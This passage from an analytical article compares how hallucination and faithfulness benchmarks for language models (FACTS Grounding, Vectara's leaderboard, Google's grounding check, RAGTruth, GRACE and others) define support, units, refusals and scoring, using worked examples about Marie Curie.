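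The four tests also define success differently. In Parametric and Search, an answer has to match a human-checked reference answer, so these tests measure truth. In Multimodal, a response has to include the essential facts on a human-written list and must not contradict that list, the image or common knowledge. A plausible detail found in none of these, such as "She was born in Warsaw", would not count against a response in Multimodal, but it makes a response fail in Grounding.

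*The FACTS Leaderboard* recommends looking at the four results separately and distinguishes factuality relative to a document from factuality relative to the world. Calling both "factuality" still makes the average look more meaningful than it is.

Using two judges instead of three also increases the risk of bias, because Google and OpenAI built both judges and the four models with the highest Grounding scores. But bias toward models from the judges' developers cannot determine the ranking by itself, since OpenAI's o3 and o4 mini had the two lowest Grounding scores.

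As of 25 March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the Grounding test with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the whole suite with an average of 67.71%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports a higher average, 68.8%, for the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the live and published figures may not be fully comparable. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since then.

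### Vectara's leaderboard for summaries

Vectara sells tools for detecting hallucinations and has run a public leaderboard since 2023. In its current version, each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sport, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara keeps the articles private. Its own detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's page about the project, lists HHEM-2.3 as the version in use and 11 May 2026 as the date of the last update.

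The instructions to the models are stricter than those in FACTS Grounding. They include "Do not infer" and a ban on using internal knowledge. Taken literally, "Do not infer" rules out ordinary conclusions that most definitions of faithfulness allow, such as the one about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy in BERTS2S's output.

The ban on inference applies to the model that writes the summary, but HHEM's score determines whether the summary passes. If HHEM accepts reasonable inferences, a model is not penalized for making them. If HHEM rejects them, the leaderboard requires something close to explicit support, the narrowest category in VeriGray. The published cutoff of 0.5 does not show whether HHEM accepts such inferences, or whether one false sentence in a long summary is enough to bring the score below the cutoff.

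Vectara's instructions allow a model to reply that it cannot summarize a text, and Vectara leaves such replies out of the hallucination rate. If a model would hallucinate in 10 of 100 summaries but refuses to summarize five of those ten articles, its rate drops from 10% to 5.3% (5 of 95). FACTS Grounding would instead count an unnecessary refusal as a failure if the judges agreed that it ignored the request.

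Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarized, so readers can see whether a low hallucination rate comes from refusals. Its list of the top 25 models included only those that summarized at least 95% of the articles. The model in the example would barely meet that threshold, and its hallucination rate would be nearly halved.

When the new version launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%. Larger reasoning models may draw more inferences than the instructions allow, but the leaderboard does not test this. It also uses different articles and a different judge from FACTS Grounding. Still, the results show that a stronger model is not always better at a task that mainly requires adding nothing beyond the source.

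Vectara has also developed a second leaderboard, FaithJudge. Tamber et al. (2025) present it as a complement to the original, which relied on HHEM alone. Relying on a single detector weakens any ranking, because a model whose writing style the detector tends to score highly will rank well whether or not its summaries are more faithful.

### Scoring sentences and spans

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a commercial service that checks a developer's text against up to 200 source extracts, called "facts". The service treats each sentence as one claim and accepts it only if the extracts entail all of it. For example, it rejects "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975" because the year is wrong, even though the names are right.

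The score for the whole text runs from 0 to 1 and roughly equals the share of claims that the source supports. So the service applies the conjunctive rule within each sentence and averages across sentences. In one example, the text reads, "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet." The source lists Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio, so the second sentence fails and the score is 0.54. If each actor had a separate sentence, the source would support two of the three sentences, and the score would probably be higher.

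The service skips sentences such as "Here is what I found." Developers can attach an author or title to each extract, so the service can also check statements about the source. If an extract states that Toronto is the capital of Ontario and has Wikipedia as its author, the service accepts both "Toronto is the capital of Ontario" and "Wikipedia cites that Toronto is the capital of Ontario". It gives less support to the claim when it is attributed to the government of Ontario.

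A high score does not guarantee correct citations. In another of Google Cloud's examples, the printed output cites the second of two extracts for the sentence "It was released in 1997", but only the first gives 1997 as the release year. The score is still 0.99 because the extracts together support the sentence.

RAGTruth uses smaller units. Its annotators mark the exact words that conflict with the source or have no basis in it. These marks locate errors more precisely than sentence-level verdicts and separate contradictions from additions, which FACTS Grounding and Google's service both treat as equally unsupported. To score a whole text, an evaluator must still decide how to combine the marks. The evaluator can judge the text unfaithful if it contains any marked span, count the spans, or calculate the share of words they contain, which a wrong digit in a date barely changes.

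### Judging the steps before the answer

FACTS Grounding evaluates a model's final response. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) instead evaluates the reasoning steps that lead to an answer. It defines a step as faithful to the context if every claim the step introduces is either directly supported by the source or follows by valid deduction from the source alone. The paper distinguishes this from process faithfulness, the sense of "faithful" used in research on explanations.

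Suppose someone asks a model which of Curie's prizes in the passage came later. The model's reasoning dates the Physics prize to 1903 and the Chemistry prize to 1911, and it answers "Chemistry". The passage supports this answer but contradicts the year 1911. A benchmark that checks only the answer would miss this error, while GRACE would mark the reasoning step as unfaithful.

The test set contains 437 reasoning traces with 2,044 steps. The questions come from four datasets, two that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages and two that use logic questions from exams. Two people independently labelled each trace, agreeing on whether a step was faithful with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, and a fifth person settled disagreements. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct final answer.

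That figure shows how much a test of answers can miss, but it is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Pham and colleagues selected traces on which judge models had disagreed. Easier traces would probably have lower rates of unfaithful steps. In the selected traces, 44% to 49% of the steps were unfaithful for the Wikipedia questions and about 30% for the exam questions.

The error labels also cover mistakes that other benchmarks miss. The "evidence neglect" category, for example, includes steps that claim information is missing when the source contains it. A benchmark that treats every admission of ignorance as harmless would not count such a step as an error.

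Some exam questions do not fit the definition. If a question asks which new fact would weaken an argument, the correct answer has to go beyond the passage, so faithfulness to the passage is a poor goal for this kind of task. Pham and colleagues used a model to filter out questions that could not be answered from the passage alone, which removed 65% of the questions in one exam dataset and 52% in the other.

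### Labelling support and correctness separately

A benchmark can record a model's use of outside knowledge without forbidding it. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) does this for questions about city neighbourhoods. A program finds the streets a person can reach on foot from a chosen point, then calculates figures about the area's population, buildings and amenities. The model receives the results as a short brief and answers questions about the place.

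Perez labels each claim by its source, either the brief or the model's training, and separately by whether it is correct. A correctness label alone would not distinguish a model that ignored the brief but guessed well from one that read it carefully.

The label for a claim's origin comes close to measuring whether a model relied on its source. The program calculates many of the figures only after someone chooses a point, so a model is unlikely to have memorized them. The label is weaker evidence of reliance for a well-known fact, such as the name of the city, because the model could have memorized it.

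Each test also includes a false statement by the user that the brief contradicts. The model has to follow the brief and reject the user's claim. The FACTS Grounding definition leaves this case unclear because it counts the whole prompt as the source. In *FaithEval*, by contrast, the source itself contains the falsehood, and the model succeeds by repeating it.

Perez tested 16 configurations of openly downloadable models in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi, ten times each. Resistance to the false statement depended more on a model's family and generation than on its size. It was partly separate from skill at reading the brief, so a model could be good at one and poor at the other. Three cities are too few to show how models would do in cities generally, but the repeated tests make it less likely that a result is a fluke.

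### One answer under four scoring rules

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the Curie passage, and a system gives this invented answer:

> Here is a short summary. Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. She won the Chemistry prize in 1912. She was born in Warsaw.

The opening sentence makes no claim about Curie. The year 1912 is false. The passage supports both prizes but not her birthplace, although the stated birthplace is true.

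Under the FACTS Grounding rule, the answer meets the request but fails because the source does not support the birthplace. Under Google's rule, the opening sentence does not count and two of the other three are supported, so the score should be around 0.67. An annotator who marks spans, as in RAGTruth, would mark the last sentence as having no basis in the source. That sentence has five of the answer's 27 words, so more than 80% of the answer by word count is free of errors. If support and truth are labeled separately, as in Perez, two of the three claims are supported and two are true, but only the Physics prize claim is both.

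Small changes to the answer show how the rules would rank competing systems:

| Answer | FACTS Grounding | Google: sentences with support | Marked spans | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | Fails | 2 of 3 | The birthplace, as baseless | 2 of 3 |
| Without the birthplace | Passes | 2 of 2 | None | 1 of 2 |
| Without the birthplace, and with 1911 for 1912 | Fails | 1 of 2 | The year, as a conflict | 2 of 2 |

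Google's rule ranks the answer without the birthplace first, the full answer second and the corrected answer last. Counting true claims reverses this order. FACTS Grounding also ranks the answer without the birthplace first, but does not distinguish between the other two.

The scores also depend on whether the polite opening sentence needs support. A benchmark that required support for every sentence would give the full answer 2 of 4 instead of 2 of 3. Under the conjunctive rule, it would fail the answer without the birthplace because the opening sentence is unsupported. None of the rules penalizes the answers for leaving out Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, unless the FACTS judges all considered this a major failure to follow the request.

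We cannot work out Vectara's verdict by hand, because HHEM produces a single score for the whole summary. The birthplace might or might not lower that score below 0.5.

### Benchmarks that test the detectors

TRUE (Honovich et al., 2022) and LLM-AggreFact (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), which was published with the MiniCheck detector, test how well detectors predict whether a source supports a text. Both combine examples that people had labelled for earlier studies. Comparing detectors across all the examples requires every example to have the same kind of yes-or-no label, although the original annotators answered different questions.

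Converting the labels involves choices that can change the answer for many examples:

- **Marked spans:** someone has to decide how many annotators must mark a span before the text counts as unfaithful. Requiring all the annotators to agree, as Maynez and colleagues did, lowers the number of unfaithful texts.
- **Three categories:** the generic replies in BEGIN can count as failures or as passes.
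- **Outside knowledge:** a label such as "world knowledge" in CLIFF or "benign" in FaithBench can become either a yes or a no.
- **Kinds of failure:** contradictions and unsupported additions both become a no, so the benchmark can no longer show which of them a detector misses.

These choices affect the ranking of detectors as well as their scores. Consider 100 texts, of which 70 have full support, 15 add something true from outside the source and 15 contain plain errors. A strict detector rejects every addition and a lenient one accepts the true additions, and neither makes any other mistakes. Their balanced accuracy depends entirely on how the benchmark labels the 15 true additions:

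| Label for true additions | Strict detector | Lenient detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 100% | 75% |
| Faithful | 91% | 100% |
| Removed from the test | 100% | 100% |

Each detector applies a reasonable definition perfectly, but the one whose policy on outside knowledge matches the benchmark's scores higher. Removing the difficult cases, as VeriGray does for its main accuracy figures, hides the difference between the two detectors.

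A collection can also combine datasets that follow different policies. If one dataset rejects true additions and another accepts them, no detector that applies a single definition can get everything right. A detector that recognizes which dataset an example comes from, perhaps by its style or subject, could adjust its answer and beat both detectors in the table. It would score higher because it had learned the habits of particular annotators, and it would be less useful for new texts because it would have no clear rule to follow.

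The unit of text that annotators judge causes a similar problem. A "yes" for a sentence means that the source supports that sentence, and a "yes" for a summary should mean that the source supports every sentence in it. *Averaging Bias* gives some reason to doubt that annotators of whole summaries apply this rule consistently.

MiniCheck's drop after Seo and colleagues corrected the labels suggests that real rankings are sensitive to labels too. It is better to keep the original labels alongside the converted ones and publish each detector's results for both. Users could then choose a detector that matches their policy on additions that are true but not in the source.

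### The design choices side by side

The table compares how the benchmarks and Google's service handle seven choices. The last column gives other designs where they differ.

| Choice | FACTS Grounding | Vectara | Google's service | Other designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted knowledge | The document only, though two of the original judges could use trivial facts | The article only, with no inference | The supplied extracts and their authors or titles | GRACE allows valid deductions from the source. Perez labels outside knowledge separately |
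| Unit | Sentences, then the whole response | The whole summary | The sentence | RAGTruth uses spans, GRACE uses reasoning steps and Perez uses claims |
| Total | One unsupported claim fails the response | An HHEM score below 0.5 fails the summary | Roughly the share of sentences with support | GRACE labels every step. RAGTruth's spans need a further rule |
| Non-claims | Exempt | The instructions forbid introductions | Exempt | In RAGTruth, there is nothing to mark |
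| Refusals | A failure if the judges agree that the response ignores the request | Outside the hallucination rate, with a separate answer rate | No special rule | GRACE counts a false claim that evidence is missing as an error |
| Omissions | A failure only if the response largely misses the request | No penalty | No penalty | FACTS Multimodal requires the essential facts |
| Truth | No effect | No effect | No effect | Perez scores correctness separately. GRACE compares faithfulness with the accuracy of the final answer |
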